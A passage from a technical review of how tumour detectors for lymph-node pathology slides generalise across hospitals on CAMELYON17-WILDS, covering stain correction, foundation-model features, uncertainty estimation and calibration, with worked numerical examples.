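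A hospital installing a detector has to pick one network, which is harder than getting a fair average for research, and the validation scores give it little guidance. For CORAL and IRM, accuracy across runs had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points at the validation hospital but about 8 points at the test hospital. This is partly because Koh and colleagues stopped each run where its validation accuracy peaked, which pushes the validation scores closer together. Choosing between methods by their accuracy at the training and validation hospitals is no safer. CORAL had the highest accuracy at the training hospitals and tied for the highest at the validation hospital, but had the lowest at the test hospital.

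Researchers also disagree about which validation data to use. Koh and colleagues got equal or better results at the test hospital when they selected networks using data from a separate hospital instead of held-back patches from the training hospitals. They note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the reverse on a different collection of datasets. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues followed that finding by selecting networks using data from the training hospitals.

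A later update to WILDS added unlabelled data to eight of its datasets but left the labelled data and the scoring unchanged, so new results can still be compared with the 2021 baselines.

### Correcting the colours or varying them

There are two possible remedies for differences in stain. Stain normalisation recolours every image to match a common reference. Stain augmentation randomly recolours the training images so that the network learns to classify tissue in many shades. Both can start from the optical density equation given earlier, in which each pixel's density is the amount of hematoxylin times hematoxylin's colour vector, plus the amount of eosin times eosin's colour vector.

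The Macenko method is a widely used form of normalisation:

1. It converts each pixel to optical densities.
2. It estimates the colour vectors of the two dyes from the image itself. Mixtures of two dyes lie roughly in a plane, between the direction of pure hematoxylin and the direction of pure eosin, so the method looks for the two edges of the cloud of pixels.
3. It works out how much of each dye every pixel contains.
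4. It combines those amounts with the colour vectors of the reference image and converts the result back to red, green and blue.

The nucleus in the earlier example has 1 unit of hematoxylin and 0.5 units of eosin. At another hospital, a unit of hematoxylin might have densities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 in red, green and blue, and a unit of eosin 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The nucleus would then have densities of 0.55, 1.25 and 0.40, and a pixel value of 147, 73, 171. If the method estimates each dye's densities correctly, it recovers the amounts 1 and 0.5. Combining those amounts with the reference dyes' densities gives a pixel value of 133, 77, 180, the same as at the original hospital.

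Augmentation uses the same decomposition but changes the amount of each dye at random. With 20% more hematoxylin and 20% less eosin, the nucleus from the original hospital becomes 119, 74, 171. The patch keeps its label, so a network that relies on an exact shade of purple makes errors in training and has to learn more stable features. A cruder version, colour jitter, varies the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the whole image without separating the dyes.

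Normalisation has to run on every image the detector receives, while augmentation is needed only during training. A bad estimate of the dyes during normalisation also distorts the image before classification, which is an obvious risk when a small patch contains almost none of one dye. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues recommend augmentation over normalisation because normalisation adds a processing step and is sometimes unstable in practice.

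Koh and colleagues cite experiments by Tellez and colleagues in which stain augmentation closed the gap between hospitals on a similar dataset made from the same slides. But WILDS exists mainly to test general algorithms, which should also work on satellite photographs or wildlife camera images, and a technique specific to stained tissue would obscure what those algorithms contribute. Its leaderboard for this dataset therefore has two tracks, one that requires training from scratch without colour-specific techniques and another that allows both colour methods and pretrained networks.

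### How much the remedies help

Zamanitajeddin and colleagues compared 30 training methods by holding out each of the five hospitals in turn. For every combination of method and test hospital, they chose three sets of training settings at random and trained three networks with each. All started from ResNet-50, a common image network, pretrained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet, except for one version pretrained on 19 million unlabelled pathology patches. They then repeated the comparison with a random 1% of the patches.

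| Method | Accuracy, all patches | Accuracy, 1% of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Stain augmentation | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| CORAL | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| Plain training | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| Pathology pretraining | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| Macenko normalisation | 93.3% | 92.0% |

With all patches, stain augmentation came first, but its lead of 0.8 points over plain training is smaller than the 0.9-point uncertainty the paper gives for it. Most of the other methods scored between 93% and 96%, and two failed to train properly. The methods differed more when trained on 1% of the patches. Pathology pretraining lost almost no accuracy, and normalisation went from worse than plain training to clearly better. CORAL fell from second place to third from last, so its high rank with all patches is a poor reason to choose it.

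Plain training reached 95.6% in the experiment by Zamanitajeddin and colleagues, 25 points above the figure of Koh and colleagues. Unlike Koh and colleagues, they used a pretrained network and standard image augmentation. They also trained on four hospitals instead of three, and averaged over all five test hospitals instead of using only the most distinctive one. The choice of test hospital probably matters least of these differences, because the easiest and hardest hospitals were only 3.5 points apart, averaged over the methods, on the F1 score, which combines missed tumours and false alarms.

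Pretraining on photographs is not enough by itself either. *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* also started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but trained on a single hospital and tested on the other four. With 10 networks per training hospital, plain training averaged only 62.4%:

| Method | Without colour jitter and blur | With colour jitter and blur |
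|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 62.4% | 85.5% |
| Macenko normalisation | 73.3% | 82.4% |
| RandStainNA | 63.6% | 87.4% |
| Nuclear masks | 89.2% | 91.8% |

Randomly changing colour and sharpness raised accuracy by 23 points over plain training, about twice the gain from normalisation. Combining the two gave lower accuracy than the random changes alone. The effect of normalisation depended heavily on the training hospital. It raised accuracy from 53.8% to 85.9% for networks trained at centre 4 but lowered it from 65.9% to 62.4% for those trained at centre 1.

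RandStainNA recolours training images to match reference colours generated at random within the range found in the training data. With one training hospital, that range is narrow, which probably explains why the method achieved so little by itself. Augmentation has to go beyond the colours in the training set to prepare a network for an unfamiliar stain.

The nuclear-mask method uses a separate program to mark the nuclei in each training image, then trains the classifier to produce similar features from the image and from the black-and-white mask. The mask keeps the shape and arrangement of the nuclei but discards their colour. Once trained, the classifier needs only the ordinary image. It reached 89.2% accuracy even without colour augmentation, which suggests that much of the information needed to recognise a metastasis remains when the stain changes, and that plain training does not use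 it.

### Pathology foundation models

By 2025 and 2026, many researchers had stopped training such networks from scratch. Instead, they passed each patch through a pathology foundation model to get a list of numbers, called features, and trained only a small classifier on those features. The classifier can be as simple as a weighted sum. This works very well on CAMELYON17 patches. *PRISM* (2026) trained on one hospital and tested on another for all 20 directed pairs, and reports an average AUROC of 0.995 for the foundation model Virchow2 and 0.992 for Prov-GigaPath, against 0.849 for CLIP, a general model pretrained on images and captions from the web.

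These numbers measure ranking, so they are not directly comparable with the accuracies above. They also don't belong on the main WILDS track, because the models were trained on large outside datasets. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, a 2026 paper that uses features from the model Phikon on the official split, states the same reservation about its own results.

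A model pretrained on outside data may already have seen images from the test hospital. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues point out that their pathology-pretrained network had an unfair advantage on another of their datasets, because its pretraining images came from the same archive. The CAMELYON17 slides are public, so anyone who evaluates a foundation model on them should check that its developers left them out of pretraining.

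### The hospital is still in the features

Foundation models have not learned to ignore stain and scanner, even when they are highly accurate at a new hospital. As described earlier, Grisi and colleagues could identify the hospital from the features of all 20 models they tested.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly the hospital shapes the features. They used 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American archive of tumour samples, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar features. Their robustness index divides the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. If 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75.

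Virchow2, with an index of 1.2, was the only one of the ten foundation models to score above 1. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier could predict the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model, and predicted the centre more accurately than the cancer type.

The signature also affected the errors. de Jong and colleagues classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours that had voted for a wrong answer. In the part of the data where all five centres were equally represented, a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, so the method had matched patches by laboratory instead of disease. Logistic regression can in principle learn to disregard irrelevant features, but it was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the voting method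 got wrong because of their centre.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, turned this work into a public benchmark, PathoROB, which includes patches from CAMELYON16 and CAMELYON17. Its robustness index uses a different scale, with a maximum of 1. According to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the study's first version found scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for 20 models, and models with more training data tended to score higher. Combining stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the features did not remove the loss of performance between centres.

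The CAMELYON part of PathoROB separates the models particularly sharply. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, measured ten models before and after additional training meant to make their features less sensitive to stain and scanner. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Index on CAMELYON, original | After additional training |
|---|---|---|
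| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.862 | 0.926 |

When Filiot and colleagues used an algorithm to group the original Phikon-v2 features, the groups matched the hospitals and were unrelated to whether a patch contained tumour. The three hospitals with 3DHistech scans merged into one cloud, while Utrecht and LabPON each formed their own. After the additional training, the groups matched tumour status instead, although none of the five hospitals had contributed images to that training. Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, which released two of the retrained models, but independent work supports the direction of their result. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports a higher index for every retrained model,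 with the largest gains on CAMELYON.

Grisi and colleagues object that the index's calculation silently excludes some patches, so its exact values deserve some caution. The index also does not measure accuracy. Prov-GigaPath has an index of 0.382 but an AUROC of 0.992 between hospitals. This is possible because a patch's features contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. The hospital can dominate the overall similarity between patches while a classifier still finds a combination of numbers that separates tumour from normal tissue.

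### When hospital and diagnosis go together

Each hospital in CAMELYON17-WILDS has equal class sizes, so a classifier cannot use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. A worked example shows what can happen without that balance.

Suppose that 80% of the training patches from hospital A contain tumour and 20% of those from hospital B. A new patch has tissue that, judged by itself, favours tumour by odds of 3 to 1. A classifier that has learned both clues multiplies the odds by 4 if the patch looks like hospital A, because tumour is four times as common there as normal tissue, and divides them by 4 if it looks like hospital B:

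| Patch resembles | Odds of tumour | Tumour probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 12 to 1 | 0.92 | Tumour |
| Hospital B | 3 to 4 | 0.43 | Normal |

Both probabilities are correct at hospitals A and B, which supplied the training data, so testing on held-back patches from them finds no fault. Now a third hospital, whose scanner and stain resemble hospital B's, installs the classifier. Half of this hospital's patches contain tumour, so the correct probability for this patch is 0.75, but the classifier still gives 0.43 and misses the tumour.

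Balancing the classes prevents this, but it requires enough examples of both from every training hospital. Removing the hospital signature from the features afterwards is riskier. De Jong and colleagues argue that the numbers that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode the disease, because hospitals treat different patients. If hospital A sees more aggressive tumours, making its features resemble hospital B's may erase part of what distinguishes an aggressive tumour.

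## Ways to obtain an uncertainty estimate

Some uncertainty methods compute a score from the tumour probability a classifier gives a patch. Others produce several probabilities for the same patch and measure how much they differ. Still others ignore the prediction and compare the patch with the training images. As *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out, researchers developed these approaches in largely separate fields with separate tests, although all are meant to catch a classifier's errors.

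### Softmax confidence

The last layer of a network produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With two classes, only the difference d between the tumour score and the normal score matters:

p(tumour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A difference of 0 between the two class logits gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2.4 gives 0.92. The confidence comes with the prediction, so it requires no extra computation.

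Confidence is low near the decision boundary, where d is 0. When Mehrtens and colleagues sorted patches by the confidence of a five-network ensemble, the most certain tumour patches were entirely tumour, with a uniform cell structure. Many of the least certain ones lay at the edge of an outlined deposit, where tissue types mix. Confidence therefore reflects ambiguity between the two classes.

A classifier's predicted probability does not measure how familiar an image is. Suppose a simple classifier uses only h, the amount of hematoxylin in the nuclei, and computes the tumour probability as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d = 5 × (h − 0.8). A normal patch with h = 0.6 gets a probability of 0.27, so the classifier correctly calls it normal, with some uncertainty. If another laboratory stains the same tissue twice as strongly, h rises to 1.2 and the probability to 0.88. At three times the stain, h is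 1.8 and the probability is 0.99. The classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer as the stain moves further from the training range. Real networks combine many features, but the same thing can happen to them.

### Several predictions for one patch

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and they may give different answers for a new patch. In Bayesian statistics, the ideal prediction averages over all of them:

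p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the patch, y its label, D the training data and w the weights. The posterior p(w | D) states how plausible each setting of the weights is, given the training data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Monte Carlo dropout and stochastic variational inference approximate it, while deep ensembles and test-time augmentation produce a variety of predictions without starting from the formula. Mehrtens and colleagues compared all four with these settings:

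| Method | What varies between predictions | Networks trained | Passes per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | The random start of training | 5 | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which parts of the network are active | 1 | 10 |
| Stochastic variational inference | The weights, drawn from fitted distributions | 1 | 10 |
| Test-time augmentation | The image | 1 | 10 |

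They also built ensembles of the last three methods. Five networks with ten passes each require 50 passes per patch, or five million for a slide with 100,000 patches of tissue.

A deep ensemble consists of networks with the same architecture, trained separately from different random weights. Their predictions differ on patches where the training data did not determine the answer, leaving it to chance. Most of the computation goes into training, but *Laplace Redux* (2021) avoided this for CAMELYON17-WILDS by averaging the predictions of five networks that the benchmark's creators had released. The paper is mainly about an alternative that needs less computation, the Laplace approximation. This method trains one network as usual, then fits a bell-shaped distribution around the final weights. The distribution is wider in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training error.

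Dropout sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero during training, so the network cannot rely on any single one. Software normally turns dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so repeated passes over the same image give slightly different predictions. This needs only one trained network, but that network must contain dropout layers.

All the dropout passes share one set of trained weights, which limits how much they can differ. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether disagreement between ten passes could separate small everyday photographs, the kind the network was trained on, from pictures of house numbers. Disagreement gave an AUROC of 0.51, about chance, while the overall uncertainty of the averaged prediction gave 0.89. Wang and colleagues suspect that the passes varied too little.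 Their dropout rate was only 0.1, so a higher rate might have done better.

Stochastic variational inference replaces each weight with a bell curve whose centre and width are learned in training. The training objective rewards a good fit to the labels and penalises curves that differ from a starting distribution, the prior. Each prediction uses weights newly sampled from these curves. The method roughly doubles the number of values to train, requires modified layers and adds a setting for how strongly the prior counts.

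Test-time augmentation alters the input image and leaves the network unchanged. Mehrtens and colleagues cropped patches at random, rotated them by multiples of 90 degrees and varied brightness by up to 20%, contrast by up to 30%, and hue and saturation by up to 10%. The method detects predictions that depend on orientation, framing or small differences in shade, but if the network makes the same error on every altered version, its prediction still looks certain.

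### Predictive entropy and disagreement

Entropy expresses the uncertainty of a prediction as a single number. For a tumour probability p,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when p is 0.5. With two classes, entropy and confidence rank patches by uncertainty in the same order, so a researcher can use either one for a single network.

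Entropy becomes more useful with several predictions p₁ to p_M, whose average is p̄. The predictive entropy H(p̄) then splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M) + I

The average on the right is the expected entropy, which measures how uncertain the members are individually. The remainder I is the mutual information, which measures how much they disagree. Researchers usually read the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, though both readings are approximate. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, so more training data could reduce it.

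The following table applies the formula to three normal patches and an ensemble of four networks:

| Tumour probabilities | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When all four networks output 0.5, their predictions agree that the patch is ambiguous. It might lie on the edge of a tumor deposit, and another network of the same kind would probably also output about 0.5.

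Four networks can average 0.5 on one patch because they all output 0.5, and on another because two output 0.99 and two output 0.01. The averaged confidence is the same for both patches, and both should go to a pathologist. Mutual information separates them by subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of their averaged output. It is zero for the first patch and 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637 nats for the second, where each network is almost certain but the networks disagree. This disagreement means that labelled examples similar to the second patch would probably help the model.

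When all four networks give a normal patch a tumor probability of 0.99, they are all wrong, but every uncertainty estimate in the table is low. No calculation based only on these four outputs can reveal the error.

### Why networks agree on an error

If four networks each misclassified 10% of patches and made their mistakes independently, all four would be wrong on only 0.1⁴ of patches, or one in 10,000. If they all failed on the same patches, all four would be wrong on one in ten.

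Networks with different random starts still train on the same images and often fit them in the same way, using whatever is easiest to learn. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) describes this as simplicity bias: training tends to favour the simplest feature that separates the classes, even when more complex features predict the label equally well. Colour is a simple feature, so if the tumour slides in the training set happen to be darker, all four networks may learn to associate dark nuclei with tumour. At a hospital that stains everything darkly, they will then give the same wrong answer with the same confidence.

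*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses images from two CAMELYON17 hospitals in which the colour cast correlates with the tumour label. It warns that developers could easily overlook this shortcut because their test images usually have the same correlation. Although CAMELYON17-WILDS has balanced classes, individual slides could still provide such cues.

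Different random starts do produce some useful variety, as the spread in accuracy of the WILDS baselines at the test hospital showed. Two such networks with accuracies of 64% and 77%, about one standard deviation below and above the average, must disagree on at least 13% of patches. However, the better network is wrong on 23% of patches, and the other may be wrong on all of those too.

Ensembles help most when their members depend on different cues. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that different irrelevant features cause different errors when the data change, so combining models that rely on different features weakens the influence of each. A network misled by colour and another misled by sharpness will often disagree, and that disagreement can be measured.

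Pagliardini and colleagues try to force such variety. They train one network normally, then train a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images from elsewhere. If the two networks give tumour probabilities p₁ and p₂ for one of those images, the penalty for agreement is

−ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The penalty for agreement is 3.9 when both networks output 0.99 and 0.02 when one outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01. If the first network relies on colour, the second has to find another way to fit the training labels. But the method also rewards disagreement on images that the first network classifies correctly, so high disagreement is partly a product of the training objective. Disagreement is informative only if it is higher for errors than for correct answers.

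### Gaussian processes on frozen features

A Gaussian-process classifier can take the place of a network's last layers. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, the foundation model Phikon turns each patch into 768 numbers, which a standard compression method reduces to 512. The classifier gives every patch a hidden score f and converts it to a probability with the same curve as softmax. Before it uses any labels, it assumes that scores average 0 and that similar patches have similar scores. The correlation between the scores of patches x and x′ is

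k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2l²))

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between their features and l is the length-scale. Patches one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and patches three length-scales apart 0.01. The training labels then pull the scores of nearby patches up or down. A patch far from all the training data keeps an average score near 0 and a wide spread, so its tumour probability returns towards 0.5. Ordinary networks have no such built-in tendency.

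This safeguard becomes strong only when a new patch is unusually far from the training patches, because the paper sets the length-scale to the typical distance between two training patches. It also depends on Phikon's features. If normal tissue from a new hospital gets features that resemble those of tumour, the classifier will confidently mislabel it as tumour.

An exact calculation needs a table with a number for every pair of training patches. For the 262,144 training patches of PCam, another lymph-node dataset, this table takes up 550 gigabytes. The paper approximates it using 200 representative patches. Even with this approximation, the posterior distribution of the scores has no simple formula, and there are two common ways to deal with this.

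Variational inference fits a simpler, bell-shaped distribution to the posterior. The usual measure of fit heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none but only lightly penalises leaving out plausible regions, so the fitted distribution can be too narrow. The alternative is to draw samples from the posterior, which the paper does with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method moves through the possible scores in long steps guided by the slope of the posterior. The paper discards 1,000 warm-up steps and averages the predictions from the next 1,000.

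The width of the score distribution affects the predicted tumour probability. Suppose a patch's score is 0, 3 or 6 with equal probability. The corresponding tumour probabilities are 0.50, 0.95 and 1.00, which average 0.82. If the distribution were so narrow that it contained only the middle score, the prediction would be 0.95.

Sampling took about 22 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 5 for the variational method, not counting the time to compute the features. The sampled version was much better calibrated at the WILDS test hospital. But the two classifiers also differed in how their representative patches and length-scales were chosen, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling, as acknowledged in the paper.

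### Credal ensembles

A credal ensemble reports a range of probabilities instead of an average. With two classes, the range runs from the members' lowest tumour probability to their highest. If five networks output 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the average is 0.84 and the range is 0.70 to 0.95.

In their CAMELYON17 experiment, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues used the width of this interval, here 0.25, as the epistemic uncertainty. Their total uncertainty is the smaller of the upper limit and one minus the lower limit, here 0.30. The interval runs from 0.01 to 0.99 for the evenly split ensemble in the entropy example, but its width is zero when all the networks output 0.99. A credal ensemble is therefore no better than any other ensemble at detecting errors that all its networks share.

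Their method also trains a single network to reproduce the ensemble's intervals. On a test set of photographs, this network took 2.3 seconds, compared with 11 for the five-member ensemble. It saves time only when making predictions, because the ensemble must be trained first, and each round of training for the single network took about as long as a round for all five members.

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that disagreement between models trained from different random starts mainly reflects randomness in training. They instead train each ensemble member on a different share of the hardest examples. With five members and batches of 128 patches, one member learns from the 64 patches with the largest errors in each batch, three learn from the worst 80, 96 and 112, and the last learns from all 128. The idea is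 that hard examples often belong to groups that are rare in the training data but may be common elsewhere. Training took about 5% longer than for an ordinary ensemble.

It is uncertain whether hard patches resemble those from another hospital. In CAMELYON17, many of them probably lie on tumour edges or have wrong labels. The method kept its advantage on photographs when the researchers randomly changed 10% or 20% of the training labels, but errors in hand-drawn outlines cluster at the edges of deposits, so the same kinds of patch could be mislabelled repeatedly.

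### Scores for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution score measures how unlike the training data an image is. Most such scores use the network's features. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average training features, scaled by how much the features normally vary, so a difference of 1 counts as 10 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1. A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the closest training patches. Both need features from the training images, which a hospital that buys a finished detector may not have.

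Other scores compare whole groups of images. A classifier two-sample test trains a second classifier to tell the new hospital's patches from the training patches. A higher AUROC for this classifier means the two groups are easier to separate. The test can show that a hospital's patches differ from the training patches, but not which of them the detector misclassifies.

A large difference from the training data may be harmless. Suppose a detector computes a score d = 3 × shape + w × colour, and a new hospital's stain raises the colour feature of every patch by 4. The stain moves the images equally far from the training data whatever the value of w. If w is 0, no prediction changes, but if w is 1, every d rises by 4, and a normal patch with d = −3 goes from a tumour probability of 0.05 to 0.73.

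Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found a real example in CAMELYON17-WILDS. They tested PathGen-CLIP, a model that classifies a patch by comparing it with short written descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. It had not trained on CAMELYON17, so they used patches from the three WILDS training hospitals as the reference. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each of the other two hospitals and compared their distances with those of batches from the reference set itself:

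| Hospital | Mahalanobis distance, relative to reference batches | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| WILDS validation | About 130 times | About −0.25 |
| WILDS test | About 270 times | +0.03 to +0.05 |

The multiples are so large partly because the reference batches came from the same set they were compared with. The order of the two hospitals is more informative. The test hospital had the greater shift but caused PathGen-CLIP no loss of accuracy, while the validation hospital caused a severe loss. The WILDS baseline networks, however, were much less accurate at the test hospital than at the validation hospital. The loss depends on the combination of model and hospital, so no score based on the images alone can predict it for every model. PathGen-CLIP's average confidence did fall at the validation hospital and rise at the test hospital, but two hospitals are too few to establish a rule.

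*Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava) distinguishes unfamiliar types of tissue from familiar tissue in an unfamiliar stain. A detector whose only classes are "tumour" and "normal" has no correct answer for a type of tissue outside them, so it should always flag it. When only the stain is unfamiliar, a correct answer still exists, and flagging every such image would make a robust detector useless at a new hospital. For these images, the uncertainty score should pick out only those the detector misclassifies.

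Different scores work better for detecting unfamiliar images and for finding a model's errors. In one of their experiments on colorectal tissue, Mahalanobis distance was better than softmax confidence at detecting tissue types left out of training, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.86. Softmax confidence was better at finding errors on artificially blurred, recoloured or otherwise damaged images, scoring 64 against 38 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found that better detection of unfamiliar images does not necessarily bring better detection of errors on familiar ones.

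### What to decide before testing

Each method has settings that change the uncertainty it reports. Adding a member to a credal ensemble can widen the interval but never narrow it, so ten networks will tend to report more uncertainty than five. The estimate from Monte Carlo dropout depends on the dropout rate, where dropout is applied and the number of passes. Mehrtens and colleagues applied it after every block of the network, with a rate of 0.3. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) applied it at three points in a slide-level classifier, with a rate of 0.25 and 15 passes. The two papers' results for "Monte Carlo dropout" therefore come from different procedures.

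Researchers should fix these settings, the uncertainty measure and any cut-off before they look at labels from the test hospital. Otherwise they can keep whichever combination happens to match the model's errors there, and the hospital is no longer unseen. *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology* (2022) notes of earlier work that even choosing a cut-off after looking at the uncertainties of the validation data can leak information. The Gaussian-process paper handled this better by choosing the number of representative patches and the sampler settings on part of PCam, then using them unchanged on CAMELYON17.

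Test-time augmentation needs care because it can change both the prediction and its uncertainty. Suppose a network gives a pale tumour patch from a new hospital a tumour probability of 0.40 and so misses it. Augmentation adds four recoloured versions, which get 0.55, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80. The average of all five is 0.62, so the patch now counts as tumour. Augmentation corrected the error because some versions looked more like the training images. This makes the prediction more robust but does not show that the uncertainty estimate is better.

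Training on recoloured images makes this distinction even harder to draw. A network that has usefully learned to ignore stain might give 0.80 for all five versions, but the predictions would also agree if the recolouring were too mild to affect a wrong prediction. A fair comparison therefore trains every network with the same augmentations, as Mehrtens and colleagues did, and reports accuracy separately from how well the uncertainty identifies the remaining errors.

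## Checking whether the stated probabilities are right at the new hospital

A cancer detector is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the patches to which it gives a tumour probability of 0.9, 90% should contain tumour. For a model f, a patch X and any probability α that the model outputs,

P(tumour | f(X) = α) = α

With a calibrated detector, a laboratory that wants a pathologist to see every patch with at least a 2% chance of tumour can set the cut-off at 0.02.

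Calibration is measured on a particular set of images, so a detector can be calibrated at its training hospitals and badly miscalibrated at another. Checking this requires labelled patches from the other hospital. Calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. When half the patches contain tumour, a model that gives every patch a tumour probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell tumour from normal tissue.

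### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test patches into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight proportional to its number of patches:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of patches in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 patches from a new hospital, and its confidence takes only two values:

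| Patches | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.17. The detector's average confidence is 0.89, but it is right on only 72% of the patches.

Two other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the tumour probability and y is 1 for a tumour patch and 0 for a normal one. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct class. For a single tumour patch they come to:

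| Tumour probability | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 6.91 |

A few very confident errors can dominate the average NLL, because the NLL of a patch has no upper limit, while its Brier score cannot exceed 1. A model that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 and an NLL of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If a detector scores higher than this on either metric, its probabilities are worse by that metric than assigning 0.5 to every patch.

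Both measures also improve when a model classifies more patches correctly, so a lower Brier score does not by itself show better calibration. ECE comes closer to isolating calibration, but Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that it depends on the choice of bins and is sensitive to small test sets.

### Correcting confidence with one number

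Temperature scaling is the simplest correction for a model that is too confident or not confident enough. It divides d, the difference between the tumour score and the normal score, by a fixed number T:

p(tumour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Researchers choose the temperature that gives the lowest NLL on labelled patches they kept out of training.

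In the example above, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The accuracy of those patches, 0.75, corresponds to ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. A temperature of 2.94/1.10 ≈ 2.7 would lower their confidence to 0.75, matching their accuracy. The same temperature lowers the confidence of the other 200 patches from 0.65 to 0.56, slightly below their accuracy of 0.60. The ECE falls from 0.17 to about 0.01.

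That repair used labels from the new hospital. A developer without such labels must fit the temperature on data from the training hospitals. If the detector is already calibrated there, the best temperature is 1, which leaves its probabilities at the new hospital unchanged.

Temperature scaling also cannot move a patch across the 0.5 cut-off, because dividing d by a positive number never changes its sign. In the earlier example, where a hospital's slide colours lower the tumour probability to 0.4 for every tumour patch and 0.1 for every normal one, every tumour patch stays below 0.5 at any temperature. Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing curve from stated probability to observed frequency, so it could map 0.4 to 1. But like temperature scaling, it needs labelled patches.

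### Several quantities share the name ECE

ECEs from different papers often cannot be compared, partly because some papers bin patches by confidence in the predicted class and others by the probability of tumour. Suppose a detector gives 100 patches a tumour probability of 0.9, and all of them contain tumour. It gives another 100 patches a tumour probability of 0.1, and 20 of those contain tumour. Its confidence is 0.9 on all 200 patches and it is right on 180 of them, so the ECE for the predicted class is 0. If the patches are binned by tumour probability instead, each group is off by 0.1 and the ECE is 0.10. Only this second version shows that the detector understates the risk of tumour in the patches it classifies as normal. *PRISM* uses the second version for tasks with two classes, while Mehrtens and colleagues use confidence in the predicted class.

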